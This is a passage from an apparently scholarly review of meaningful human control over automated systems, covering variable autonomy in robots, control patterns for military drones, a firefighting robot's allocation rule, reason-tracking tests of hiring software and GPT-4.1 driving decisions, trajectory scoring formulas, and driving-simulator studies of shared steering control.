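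Many people take part in NATO's process, but the joint force commander is responsible for carrying out the campaign. That role is easy to overlook when applying the process to companies. When control is divided, someone like the commander needs to understand how the parts fit together and be able to stop the system. In the hiring case this would probably be the head of recruitment, who would also need a say over the budget and the vendor contract, since some faults can be fixed only with more staff time or a different model.

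The law doesn't necessarily ensure that there is such a person. As Baum and colleagues explain, the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make effective human oversight possible, and requires the organisations that use the systems to assign competent people to it. Both can meet these duties without anyone examining how their work fits together. It is also unclear whether a firm that writes a detailed agenda for an AI system would be modifying it substantially enough to take on a provider's duties, and this uncertainty could discourage firms from writing one.

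The owner also needs to be able to get a design changed after something goes wrong. In Calvert's framework, pressure from society can bring experience with a system to designers and regulators, but this often requires a trigger, and a few rejected applicants are unlikely to attract much attention. Even a planned review may reveal little. After the F-16 mission, the damage assessment often establishes little more than where the bombs hit because the view of the target is limited, and staff may need further intelligence to learn what the attack did.

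The speed of this route also matters. If the vendor updates its software every three months and the employer runs a round of 1,000 applicants every two weeks, the faulty transcription program could process about 6,000 more people before the vendor fixes it. The owner therefore needs an interim measure, such as sending every recording with a doubtful transcript to a recruiter. The employer could test the arrangement by planting a fault in a trial round, without warning the staff, and counting the days until someone reports it, the owner stops the scoring and the vendor corrects the fault.

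## Variable autonomy: changing who controls what during operation

Sending every doubtful transcript to a recruiter moves some decisions from the software to a person while the system is running. A system has variable autonomy when the division of control between person and machine changes during operation. Most research on variable autonomy concerns robots. *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2021) describes how workers at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant steered inspection robots by remote control after the 2011 tsunami. They often worked for many hours in protective suits, after only brief training. The robots had some autonomous functions, but nobody trusted those functions enough to use them. A robot that drove itself along clear corridors and handed back control at a blocked staircase would have let the workers rest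 without leaving every decision to the machine.

### What changes hands, and how

*Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics* (Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 42 papers on robots with variable autonomy. The papers used six different names for the idea. Some designs switch between full manual control and full autonomy, others have fixed levels in between, and the most fine-grained ones adjust single functions. In one study, for example, the operator set where a simulated drone could fly by itself and for how long.

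Designs also differ in who can start a change of control. If only the operator can, she has to notice that a change is needed. If only the software can, it may hand control to somebody who isn't paying attention. In a mixed-initiative design both can start a change, but when Chiou and colleagues tested such a design on a physical robot, the operator and the switching software sometimes competed for control.

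The trigger for a change of control can be the task, the operator, the robot or the surroundings. A robot might hand over control when a decision is sensitive, its navigation is failing or it has entered unfamiliar ground. It might take over when a wristband sensor indicates that the operator is under stress. Designers can also fix the changes before operation by assigning a level of autonomy to each part of the task. This makes it easier to show that the robot respects a legal limit, but harder for the robot to cope with surprises.

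Finally, the person has to know that control has changed and why. In *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* (2026), people shared an assembly task with a robot. When the robot reassigned pieces based on task constraints and the distance between hand and object, only 31% of participants could name those factors, 38% said they couldn't understand the reasons, and 30% hadn't paid attention to them. Everyone understood the version in which the robot followed spoken requests, but people would be expected to know about their own requests.

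### The case for accountability, responsibility and transparency

Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2021), in *Let Me Take Over*, argue that variable autonomy secures meaningful human control by supporting accountability, responsibility and transparency. They start from the premise that a person's presence isn't enough, since she may lack the information or the means to influence the result.

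Designers of a system that transfers control must specify who can take over which function, from whom and under what conditions, details that a fixed design can leave open. These definitions support responsibility, because people know their duties beforehand, and accountability, because an investigator can later find out who had which role. The person taking over also has to understand the situation quickly, so the system must give her the right amount of information at the right moment, which supports transparency.

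Methnani and colleagues apply the argument to the Apple Card, a credit card for which Goldman Sachs supplied the lending system. Customers complained that men received much higher credit limits than their wives, some of whom had better credit scores. Staff told them an algorithm had decided, and applicants had to wait six months to appeal. New York's financial regulator found no unlawful discrimination but criticised the lack of transparency and the poor response to customers. Methnani and colleagues argue that with variable autonomy, a contested decision would pass to a known person who could inspect the system, explain the result and correct it.

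This would have helped the customers, but so would an ordinary appeals office with access to the lending system. The argument shows that a well-designed transfer of control requires clear roles and good information, not that transferring control produces them. A badly designed transfer can make matters worse. Reinmund and colleagues ask who should be accountable if control of a robot changes unexpectedly. A care robot might stop reminding a patient to take her medicine because it has handed the task to a nurse who never saw the message. At a minimum, the system should log who controlled each function at each moment and whether that person acknowledged the transfer.

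### Five patterns of control

van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2025), in *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*, describe five ways for people to control a machine.

| Pattern | How people exercise control | What they need | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | One person steers or supervises the machine as it acts | An accurate picture of the current situation | A small reconnaissance drone |
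| Distributed real-time | Several people do this together | A complete picture between them | A Reaper drone, with a pilot, a sensor operator and support staff |
| Prior | A person gives precise instructions beforehand | Foresight about the situations the machine will meet | The Harpy, a weapon that searches for a particular radar signal and attacks its source |
| Goal-based | A person sets a goal and the machine chooses the actions | Foresight, and an understanding of how the machine pursues goals | A navigation system that is given a destination |
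| Human-machine teaming | People and machines coordinate when necessary and otherwise work separately | Justified trust in the team | An imagined house search by two soldiers and two robots |

The patterns differ in what people control (actions, goals or joint work), when they control it and how many of them do so. Meaningful control depends on people having enough spare mental capacity to exercise it and on the machine behaving predictably enough in its surroundings.

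The two variables limit which pattern a team can use. An operator who is too busy to supervise a drone can give it instructions in advance, but only if she can predict what it will encounter. If she can't, she has to watch the drone, which she is too busy to do. None of the first four patterns then gives her meaningful control. Teaming is meant to cope with such conditions, but van Diggelen and colleagues consider it infeasible with current AI, so it is sensible not to operate the machine in these conditions yet.

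They give no threshold for either variable, but the Harpy shows how a designer can limit how much an operator must foresee. It searches for at most two hours, so its operator only has to predict what will happen in that time. Even two hours may be too long if the target radar is on a lorry that could park beside a hospital.

A system could switch between the patterns during operation, though they aren't themselves a scheme for doing so. In one of their examples, somebody plans a drone's route over a village to avoid its sacred buildings, but the drone then meets an unexpected funeral procession. Under prior control, the person may have lost meaningful control at that point. A variable-autonomy design could make the drone climb away from any unexpected crowd and request instructions, which would switch it to real-time control. That works only if the drone can detect the crowd, the radio link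 holds and somebody is free to answer.

### An allocation rule for a rescue robot

In *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024) propose that the operator make the morally sensitive decisions and the robot make the rest. They plan to ask people to rate the moral sensitivity of various fire situations from 1 to 7, and to use the ratings to predict the sensitivity of new situations. If the predicted sensitivity is above a threshold, the robot would pass the decision to the operator.

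A simple version, with invented numbers, could be

s = 1 + 2v + 0.05t + 2c,

where v is the number of victims the robot has detected, t is how many minutes the fire has burned, and c is 1 if the building may collapse and 0 otherwise. If s is at least 4, the operator decides. Otherwise the robot decides and explains why, and she can overrule it at any time. Because a person may not respond, as Methnani and colleagues warn, the rule also needs a fallback. If she doesn't answer within 30 seconds, the robot holds its position and alerts a second operator.

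In the first case, the robot finds an unconscious man under a damaged ceiling, 20 minutes into the fire. The score is 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 = 6, so the operator decides whether to send firefighters in.

In the second case, the fire has also burned for 20 minutes, but the building is sound and the robot has detected nobody. The score is 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 2. The robot therefore decides by itself to fight the fire before searching the last room, where a child is hiding behind a wall that blocks the robot's thermal camera. If the robot had detected the child, the score would have been 4 and the operator would have decided.

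The rule fails here because the missing information makes a dangerous situation look routine. The operator may have heard from a neighbour that a child lives there, but the robot gives her no reason to step in. Its explanation, "no victims detected", might even reassure her.

The team could add 2 points while any room remains unsearched, which would raise the second case to 4. But from the twentieth minute, the robot would then pass every decision to the operator until it had searched the whole building. In an office block with 40 rooms, she would be close to steering it by hand. It might be better for the robot to list the unsearched rooms each time it keeps a decision, so that she can compare the list with what she knows.

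Software can also learn allocation rules. *Intent-driven LLM ensemble planning for flexible multi-robot manipulation* mentions a learned system that outperformed fixed levels of autonomy under changing conditions. A learned rule may handle more situations, but it is harder to check by hand than the formula above.

### What five experts proposed to measure

Verhagen and colleagues held an online focus group to find out whether such a design gives people meaningful control. Five experts, two from computer science and one each from engineering, law and human factors, spent about an hour and a half responding to six deliberately provocative statements about measuring that control.

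Most of them considered Calvert's cascade model useful for the tracing condition, and none knew a better way to quantify it. The model scores four aspects of control in order, and a low score on one aspect caps the later scores. Verhagen and colleagues combined these scores with measures from the discussion.

| Aspect | Proposed measure |
|---|---|
| Who exercises operational control | A score based on the design, plus the operator's own rating of how much control she had |
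| How involved the operator is | A score based on the design, plus questions about the situation during random pauses in a simulation |
| Whether she can understand the robot and interact with it | Questions about the robot's behaviour during the pauses, plus how well she corrects its allocations |
| Whether she understands her moral responsibility | An interview afterwards, plus the share of outcomes that follow firefighting guidelines |

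The interview also covers why she missed things. All the experts thought that misses caused by overload indicate a lack of meaningful human control, and that the reasons matter when an operator doesn't realise a decision is sensitive. An operator who received too many messages needs a robot that sends fewer, whereas one who didn't recognise the moral problem may need training.

Her corrections are measured on the decisions the robot assigns to itself. If such a decision is morally sensitive, as with the hidden child, she scores a hit by stepping in and a miss by not stepping in. If it isn't sensitive, stepping in is a false alarm. The hit rate is hits / (hits + misses), and the true discovery rate is hits / (hits + false alarms).

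Suppose the robot keeps 40 decisions, 10 of which are sensitive, and the operator steps in on 7 of those 10 and on 5 of the other 30. Her hit rate is 70% and her true discovery rate is 7/12, or about 58%. Both rates are worth reporting, although two of the experts thought that only the hit rate matters for meaningful human control. An operator who took over all 40 decisions would have a perfect hit rate but a true discovery rate of 25%, and the robot would save her no work. In a real fire, the needless interventions would use up the attention she needs for the next sensitive decision.

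The experts also advised against using only the final cascade score. In an example from Verhagen and colleagues, an overloaded operator scores 3, 3, 0 and 0, and an inexperienced one scores 3, 3, 2 and 2. The overloaded operator has the lower final score, but her problem may be easier to fix because it comes from a single weakness in her ability to interact with the robot.

All five rejected a minimum score and preferred aiming for the highest score possible. This is reasonable for comparing two designs, but a fire service also has to decide whether a robot is good enough to use at all, and without a minimum it has to judge that some other way.

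Five experts can establish that a measure is plausible, identify what it leaves out and show where specialists disagree, but they can't establish that the measures are reliable, that they agree with one another or that high scores go with better decisions in a fire. All five had published on meaningful human control, but none was listed as having a firefighting background, and a single researcher coded the discussion. Verhagen and colleagues argue that a small group suits a specialised subject, and they planned a follow-up simulation study. In a later experiment, reported in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, 72 participants worked with simulated firefighting agents, and meaningful human control was higher with the less autonomous agent.

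### Readiness that fades

In *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) object that work on variable autonomy and meaningful human control treats people's ability to take over as stable and always available. They distinguish attention, which can lapse and recover within a session, from skill, which fades over weeks to years without practice. A pause may restore an operator's attention, but it won't bring back a lost skill. They accept that people relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, but an emergency doesn't leave time for relearning.

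The objection is only partly fair to the literature. Methnani and colleagues discuss skill loss and warn that people may not respond. Bakirtzis, Chiou and Theodorou (2024), in *Negotiating Control*, even present variable autonomy as a solution to people's inability to stay focused while monitoring robots. These designs address lapses of attention, but they deal much less with what happens to an operator after a year in which the robot has done most of the work.

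The experiments don't fill this gap. Most of the studies that Reinmund and colleagues reviewed took place in simulations or artificial test arenas, and many of the participants were students or members of the research team. Such studies can show how well somebody takes over during a trial, but not whether a firefighter still could after months of routine use.

The evidence Margondai and colleagues cite is suggestive, and they present no new data. The most relevant study found that after doctors had routinely used AI assistance for several months, they detected fewer precancerous growths in colonoscopies done without it. The study was observational, so something else may have changed over the same period. They also cite poorer spatial memory among heavy users of satellite navigation, and weaker recall among people who wrote essays with a language model. Other research found that people who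 return to manual control after a long period of automation respond more slowly and make more mistakes. Margondai and colleagues acknowledge that several of their sources are preprints or correlational, and call the pattern "convergent rather than conclusive". None of the findings they describe concerns operators of variable-autonomy robots.

Still, the allocation rule may leave operators with too little practice. Suppose a fire service attends 50 fires a year, the robot hands over three decisions at each, and ten operators share the work. Each operator then makes 15 of these decisions a year, all of them hard. If the robot also handles the easy ones, she gets little other practice.

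The simplest response is regular practice without AI support, which Margondai and colleagues recommend. For defence and aerospace, they propose rotations in which operators take turns working unaided. They would also measure unaided performance and treat it as an indicator of readiness, alongside the condition of the equipment. In the fire service, each operator could spend one shift a month steering the robot by hand in a training building. Practice takes staff time, so it reduces the savings from the robot.

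Another option is to transfer control earlier. If an operator needs 60 seconds to understand a situation and the robot will reach the decision in 20, the request comes 40 seconds too late. The robot could alert her when the score reaches 3 and is rising, though some of these alerts would be unnecessary. Margondai and colleagues also suggest involving people before they see the machine's answer. A doctor, for example, would record a preliminary diagnosis before seeing the AI's recommendation. They cite an experiment in which designs that make people think first reduced reliance on wrong advice, although people found them more effortful and liked them less. They acknowledge that no design has yet been shown to prevent the gradual loss of skill.

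They would also make a person who takes over responsible for what follows only if her ability to exercise control had been restored. Otherwise, she would continue to share responsibility with the developers and the organisation that deployed the system. This applies the rule that responsibility shouldn't exceed ability, but nobody can examine an operator's skills during a fire. The fire service would have to test her beforehand, perhaps by planting ten wrong allocations in a simulated fire and counting how many she catches.

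How often the service should test unaided skill depends on an untested prediction. Margondai and colleagues expect this skill to hold up fairly well at first and then drop sharply, at a point that differs from person to person. A test every three months would show a steady decline in time to correct it, but if skill drops sharply, an operator could pass in March and be unfit to take over in April. The average for all ten operators could still fall smoothly even if each operator's skill dropped sharply, so the service would need to follow each operator's results separately.

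## Testing whether a system responds to human reasons

The fire service can find out whether an operator is still fit to take over by planting wrong allocations and counting how many she catches. Testers can examine the system in much the same way, by changing one input at a time and comparing what it does. This is a fairly direct test of the tracking condition.

### If the reason had been different

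Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use a Wimbledon final to show that a true belief with good grounds can fall short of knowledge. A viewer goes to get a coffee when Federer is about to beat Nadal. Rain stops the match, and the BBC switches to last year's final, in which Federer also beat Nadal. She comes back, sees Federer serving for the match, turns off the television and concludes that he is this year's champion. Play then resumes and he wins. She had good grounds for her true belief, but she would have believed the same if he had lost, so she didn't know that he was the champion.

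A system can be right by luck in the same way. To rule this out, a tester can write the system's decision as d(r, x), where r stands for the relevant reasons and x for everything that shouldn't matter. The system tracks the reasons if

d(r′, x) ≠ d(r, x) whenever the new reasons r′ call for a different decision, and

d(r, x′) = d(r, x) whenever only something irrelevant changes.

For the wolf classifier, r is the animal and x includes the snow. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want the classifier to give the right answer in "a great variety of possible worlds", for instance with snow and with green vegetation. Nobody can test every variation, so testers have to guess which irrelevant factors the system might have picked up from its training data. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also mention a system that allegedly learned to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones by the clouds in the pictures.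 A tester who varied the mud and camouflage but not the weather would have approved it.

### Fifty pairs of recordings

The employer can run this test on the hiring software by having actors record pairs of answers, as for teamwork, and counting both kinds of error. In 25 pairs, only one version explains how the speaker calmed an angry caller, and the hiring manager thinks this version should pass and the other should fail. In the other 25 pairs, the words and delivery are the same, but the actor records one version in a tidy office and the other in a dim kitchen. The results below are invented.

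| Software | Missed the relevant change (of 25) | Reacted to the irrelevant change (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects everyone | 25 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin for each recording | about 19 | 12 or 13 |
| The current model | 7 | 4 |
| The same model with the video switched off | 11 | 1 |

The employer needs both columns, because software that rejects everyone always gives the same result and so would satisfy the earlier requirement about lighting and background. Testers should compare scores as well as decisions, because a very low pass mark would hide the effect of most changes in either column.

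Switching off the video produces 12 errors in total instead of 11, but choosing the better version requires someone to decide which kind of error is worse. Every applicant records in some room, so a reaction to rooms can affect anyone, while the missed changes mostly hurt applicants with good experience of angry callers. The numbers are also rough, because 4 reactions in 25 pairs are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 5% and 36%.

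The fifty pairs vary only the applicants' recordings, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the system to respond to what the employer wants as well. Suppose customers complain, and the employer decides that talking callers into buying extras no longer counts in an applicant's favour. The tester can replay the old recordings, and applicants who boast about their sales should now score lower. A model trained on past staff evaluations will give the same scores as before, so it fails this test until somebody retrains it, however well it did on the pairs.

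### Asking experts what a car should consider

A tester also needs a list of relevant reasons. The hiring manager can write one for the call centre, but many people have a legitimate interest in how a car behaves. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) looked for such reasons by interviewing 18 of the 35 automated-vehicle experts they had contacted. Twelve of the 18 worked in academia and six in industry, and all but one were based in the Netherlands, the United States or the United Kingdom.

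The experts answered open questions about what a vehicle should consider when it plans a manoeuvre. One said that a car aiming for zero risk would never move. Another worried that lanes reserved for automated vehicles would shut out people who can't afford one. A third thought a car should adapt to the speed of surrounding traffic when sticking to the posted limit would be more dangerous. The researchers sorted the answers into thirteen categories, including safety, legal compliance, efficiency, comfort, fairness and environmental responsibility. They then placed these on four levels from moral to operational, following Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's scale from distal to proximal reasons.

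This list is a much better starting point than one engineers make up by themselves, but five of its thirteen categories rest on a single expert each. The researchers also interviewed these people for their expertise, so the list includes cyclists' interests only as the experts imagine them.

The experts then watched a video, based on a real case, of a Tesla staying behind a slow cyclist on a road with a double yellow line. The line prohibits overtaking, but the opposite lane is empty, and in this version the passenger has an important meeting. Six experts said that the car should overtake. Only one, who was also the only one with a background in law, said that it should stay behind. The answers also depended on local rules, since another expert pointed out that British law allows drivers to overtake a cyclist riding below 10 mph.

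Experts cited safety both for following and for overtaking. One expected the car to follow because overtaking is risky, and another wanted it to overtake because holding up traffic is risky. This is a problem for the conditional test, because the claim that the car would behave differently if safety mattered more can't be checked until somebody specifies how its behavior would change.

The wording of the question makes the answers harder to use. The researchers wanted normative reasons, following the distinction in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, but they asked what the traffic participants *would* do next. Many experts who predicted overtaking meant that an impatient driver would take over the steering wheel. Impatience explains the driver's behavior, but it isn't necessarily a reason for a car to overtake. The researchers separate predictions from recommendations, which helps but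 leaves only a few recommendations. From these they derive three guidelines: always put safety first, prefer the practical option when strict rule-following would defeat other legitimate aims, and otherwise obey the law, with carefully limited exceptions.

### Telling a model the reasons

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text, so testers can give it new reasons without retraining it. These models can also explain their decisions, but the reasons in a plausible explanation may not have influenced the decision. *CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested whether changing the reasons given to a model changes its decisions.

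Each model received a still image from a driving simulator and a written description of the scene. The car had spent 24 seconds behind a cyclist, who was ten metres ahead and riding at 13 km/h on a road with a double solid line. The model had to choose between overtaking and staying behind. One prompt told the model only that it was the decision-making part of an automated vehicle. Others added all thirteen categories of reasons from the interviews and told the model to always put avoiding physical harm first and weigh the rest against each other. Some also told the model to reason step by step, or to compare the two options as separate branches. The researchers ran each prompt 30 times on three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They left out newer models because of cost and access.

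| Prompt (clear road, nobody behind) | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Role and reasons | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Role and reasons, step by step | 30 | 28 | 8 |
| Role and reasons, comparing branches | 30 | 25 | 11 |

The numbers are how many times in 30 runs the model chose to overtake. No model did so when the prompt left out the reasons, and the researchers report the same result for prompts that asked for step-by-step or branching thought without giving reasons.

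The abstract presents this as a test of whether reasons causally influence decisions, though the discussion disclaims any causal conclusion. The added text clearly caused the change, since nothing else differed, but it is less clear that the reasons in the text did. The text also described obeying the law as one consideration among several, and the model may have treated this as permission to break the rule. The researchers always included all thirteen categories, so they can't tell which mattered. It would have been better to remove one category at a time, or to try a list of the same length that puts the law first. If the model overtook just as often with that list, it would be responding to the presence of a list rather than its content.

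The benchmark also has less support than it appears to. The researchers counted overtaking as correct because a "clear majority" of experts had recommended it. According to the 2025 interview paper, that majority was six of the seven experts who said what the car should do.

### Which reasons the model ignored

For the second stage, the researchers kept GPT-4.1 with the branching prompt, which had given the experts' answer most reliably. They added an oncoming car and varied how far away it was, whether another car was waiting behind, whether the passenger was in a hurry, and how long the passenger's car had followed the cyclist. They also varied whether the model's explanation was limited to a few sentences or could be any length. They ran each of the 120 combinations 30 times, for a total of 3,600 decisions.

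They fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a yes-or-no outcome. The baseline is an oncoming car 1.7 seconds from collision, nobody behind, no hurry, 12 seconds of following and no limit on the explanation. Each row below changes one factor from this baseline.

| Change from the starting point | Predicted chance of overtaking |
|---|---|
| None | 12.4% |
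| Oncoming car 8.5 seconds away | 74.3% |
| Another car waiting behind | 34.9% |
| Passenger in a hurry | 5.6% |
| 24 seconds of following | 11.9% |
| Explanation in a few sentences | 0.2% |

These predictions are approximate. With 1.7 seconds to spare, the model almost never overtook in the actual runs, so the predicted 12.4% is too high.

The strong response to the distance of the oncoming car is the study's best evidence of tracking. It suggests that the reasons did more than give blanket permission to cross the line. But the time spent behind the cyclist had no detectable effect (p = 0.70), although the researchers had chosen it because long following makes cyclists uncomfortable and drivers impatient. The passenger's hurry made overtaking less likely, the opposite of the expected effect. The researchers call this a more conservative strategy, and it may be right, since being late is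 a poor reason to risk someone else's safety. But if the expected response had been written down beforehand, the result for hurry would count as a failure. If a change in either direction counts as responsiveness, only a model that never changes its answer could fail the test.

The effect of a car waiting behind also changed direction. It made overtaking more likely when there was an oncoming car, but in an earlier check on a clear road it had cut the number of overtakes from 23 to 12 out of 30. Nobody has explained why a car waiting behind should count for overtaking in one case and against it in the other.

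The most worrying result is in the last row. The permitted length of the model's explanation has nothing to do with whether the model should overtake, so length belongs in x and not in r. Yet it had the largest coefficient in the regression. With an oncoming car 8.5 seconds away, the model overtook in 28 of 30 runs when it could write freely and in none when it had to be brief. The researchers think that a short answer leaves the model less room to reason. This is plausible, but the result still means that a formatting instruction can outweigh every human reason on the list.

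It also creates a practical problem. In the earlier check, answers without a length limit took 17 to 20 seconds on average, which is too slow for a decision in traffic, while short answers took 4 to 6. The researchers therefore used short answers when they connected the model to a simulated car. The car overtook on a clear road and stayed behind when another car was coming. However, with short answers the model had almost never overtaken in front of an oncoming car, whatever else changed, so the configuration that was fast enough to use hardly responded to the other reasons.

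It is also unclear whether overtaking was right when a car was coming. The researchers counted the 28 overtakes as agreement with the experts, but the experts had judged a scene with an empty opposite lane. Overtaking may still have been acceptable, since drivers in a study the paper cites overtook cyclists with about 3.3 seconds to spare on average. To find out, someone would have to ask the experts about a scene with an oncoming car.

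### Scoring a planned route

With a language model, nobody can see how much each reason counts. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, make this explicit with a formula that scores each trajectory, or planned path, a car could take:

S(T) = B(w) · Σᵢ wᵢ Σ_b α_ib F_ib(T)

F_ib(T) measures, from 0 to 1, how well trajectory T serves reason b of person i, averaged over its duration. The weight α_ib is how much that reason matters to that person, and wᵢ is how much the person counts compared with the others. The balance factor B(w) is 1 when everyone has the same weight and falls to 0 when anyone's weight is 0.

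They apply it to another version of the cyclist scene. The cyclist rides at 5 km/h on a rural road with a 30 km/h limit and no oncoming traffic. Three people have one reason each, and each reason has a weight of 1/3. The policymaker wants the car to stay in its lane, the driver wants to avoid delay, and the cyclist wants enough space and doesn't want a car behind him for long. The car can overtake with a small, medium or large gap, or stay behind. Overtaking with the small gap scored highest, and staying behind scored lowest.

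It is odd that the tightest pass wins when a cyclist's safety is one of three reasons, and the formula's details suggest why. Satisfaction declines exponentially, with the same constant of 0.2 for distance and for time. If the car passes one metre closer than the cyclist wants, his score drops to e^(−0.2), or about 0.82, while it passes. If this lasts for 2 seconds of a 20-second trajectory and he is otherwise content, his average is still 0.98. A driver who has to wait ten seconds longer than she has patience for drops to e^(−2), or about 0.14, and keeps falling. So a brief danger hardly counts, and a long delay counts a lot. (This assumes metres and seconds, which the constants seem to require.)

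The interviewed experts treated safety as non-negotiable, but in a weighted sum, enough impatience can outweigh it. A designer who agrees with the experts should first discard any trajectory that passes too close, then use the score only to choose among the rest. The prompt in CARE-Drive came closer to this by always giving top priority to avoiding physical harm.

The balance factor is meant to ensure that no one's reasons are ignored, but it depends only on the weights and not on the trajectory. It multiplies the scores of all four trajectories by the same number, so it can't change which one wins, unless a weight is zero and all the scores become zero. It can warn a designer about lopsided weights, but it can't stop the car from choosing a path that serves the cyclist badly. (For weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the paper gives a factor of 0.487. The formula as printed gives about 0.404, and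 the published figure results from leaving out a division.)

### Who sets the weights

Suryana and colleagues also varied the weights and found that small changes can alter which trajectory scores highest. In an invented example, overtaking scores 0.6 for the policymaker, 1.0 for the driver and 0.9 for the cyclist, and staying behind scores 1.0, 0.5 and 0.7. If the driver and the cyclist share the remaining weight equally, the car overtakes when the policymaker's weight is 0.46 and stays behind when it is 0.47. The car has to choose, but a difference of 0.01 would be hard to defend to a cyclist or a judge as the reason for its choice.

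They don't say which weights are right, and they call the equal weights a simplification. They also admit that the functions may misrepresent people's reasons. For example, their functions treat crossing the line as a matter of degree, but a police officer might see it as simply legal or illegal. They suggest that regulators could use the scores to examine a car's planned behaviour without seeing its source code, and that observers could work backwards from a chosen trajectory to the weights that would produce it. But many different weights would usually fit the same choice, so an observer would need to see the car in quite a few situations to infer what it prioritises.

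A score can also be used while the car is driving. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025) describes a supervisor that makes the car replan when its reason score falls below a threshold, without changing the planner. The trajectory study used a threshold of 0.7. The supervisor makes the car respond to the scoring formula, so the car satisfies the tracking condition only as far as the formula captures the human reasons.

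All of these results come from variations on one scene, which the same research group took from a single video of a Tesla, so they are little evidence of how a car would treat a pedestrian at a crossing or a bus pulling out. Even for the cyclist, the experts mostly thought that breaking the rule was right, so a car that is too willing to break rules would look good. The group could add scenes in which staying behind is clearly right, such as a blind bend where the opposite lane looks empty because nobody can see round the corner. People outside the group should write these scenes and record the expected decision and the reason for it before anyone runs the model.

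## Experiments with people who share control with a machine

CARE-Drive and the trajectory scores concern what a car would do if nobody interfered. When a driver can take the wheel, her control depends on whether she notices a problem in time and whether the car gives way. Experimenters can observe both in a simulator, but it is easier to ask her how much control she had. Her answer measures her felt control, whereas her actual control is her ability to change what happens when she has a reason to. Three experiments by researchers at Delft University of Technology and TNO measured felt control in some detail and actual control only in part.

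### Eight failures in fourteen minutes

For *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) put 24 drivers in a simulator with a virtual-reality headset and a steering wheel that can push back. The drivers were students and researchers at the university, aged 23 to 36. Each drove a 1.4-kilometre stretch of rural road nine times, the first time without automation. The car kept to 50 km/h by itself, so the drivers could only steer. To pass slower traffic, they had to pull out into the opposite lane between oncoming cars.

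In the other eight runs, software helped to steer. Four of these used haptic shared control, in which the driver and the software apply force to the wheel at the same time, so she can feel which way the software is steering and push against it. The other four used traded control. The software stopped steering as soon as the driver turned the wheel with more than a slight force, and it resumed once she had stopped doing so for more than a second.

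In each of these eight runs, the software steered towards a motorcycle without warning, as if its camera had missed the rider. The car would hit the motorcycle unless the driver intervened. The researchers had told the drivers that the automation might misdetect objects and that they had to step in when it behaved unsafely.

After each run, the drivers rated seven statements from 1 to 10. Three were about compatible representations: whether the car understood the driver's intentions, whether the driver understood the car, and whether they were working towards the same goal. The others were about sufficient control, feeling responsible, safety and trust. No statement covered the moral operational design domain, because it was the same in both modes and couldn't explain a difference between them. That makes sense for a comparison, but the ratings don't address whether a car that can fail to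 detect a motorcycle should be overtaking on this road.

Eight failures in about 14 minutes of driving will also keep drivers alert. *Haptic Shared Control for Dissipating Phantom Traffic Jams* (2022) describes a design closer to ordinary driving, with a single failure after eight minutes. The researchers then fed the speed controller a false reading of 1,000 metres for the gap to the car ahead, so the car sped up. They ended the session once the driver had regained control, because a second failure would not have been a surprise.

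### What drivers did and what they felt

George and colleagues predicted eight differences in behaviour between the modes, and four of them held.

| Measure | Prediction for shared control, compared with traded control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time after the failure | Shorter | Held |
| Greatest force the driver applied | Lower | Held |
| Smallest time to collision with the motorcycle | Longer | Held |
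| Number of takeovers | Higher | Held |
| Conflict between the driver's and the software's steering | Lower | No detectable difference |
| Steering reversals per second | Fewer | No detectable difference |
| Jerkiness of the car's path | Lower | No detectable difference |
| Deviation from the software's path | Greater | No detectable difference |

The two largest differences, in takeovers and reaction time, are also the hardest to interpret. A takeover under traded control meant that the driver had switched the software off, while under shared control it meant that the driver and the software had started to push against each other, which is a normal part of driving that way. The researchers also detected the driver's reaction from different signals in the two modes. Time to collision meant the same thing in both modes, and it is the measure closest to what matters, avoiding the motorcycle.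 Shared control did better on this measure too, but by about a third of a standard deviation, compared with more than one for takeovers and reaction time.

The researchers then tested 15 predicted relations between what the drivers did and how they rated the car, and only one held. The more a driver and the software pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them (slope −0.34, p = 0.001). Drivers who reacted more slowly to the failure reported more control (slope 0.24, p = 0.014), the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

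With 15 tests at the usual 5% level, there would be roughly an even chance of at least one significant result even if no relation existed. A common correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which lowers the threshold to about 0.003. The result for steering conflict is still significant at this threshold, but the one for reaction time isn't and could well be due to chance. The lack of a clear result for the other 13 relations is only weak evidence that they don't exist, because 24 drivers are too few to reveal a modest relation.

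If the reversed result is real, it matters for anyone who wants to use ratings to measure control. One explanation is that drivers who feel in control become complacent and react late. George and colleagues doubt this because shared control had both higher control ratings and quicker reactions. But their statistical model already accounts for the mode, so the slope describes differences within each mode. A driver could feel more in control in the shared mode overall and still react late on the runs where she felt most in control. Their other explanation is that a late reaction needs a bigger correction, which feels more like control, so a near miss could raise a driver's rating.

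Participants also rated shared control higher for sufficient control, understanding the car, working together, safety and trust. The researchers hadn't predicted these differences and didn't correct for the number of comparisons, so they treat the results as leads for later experiments.

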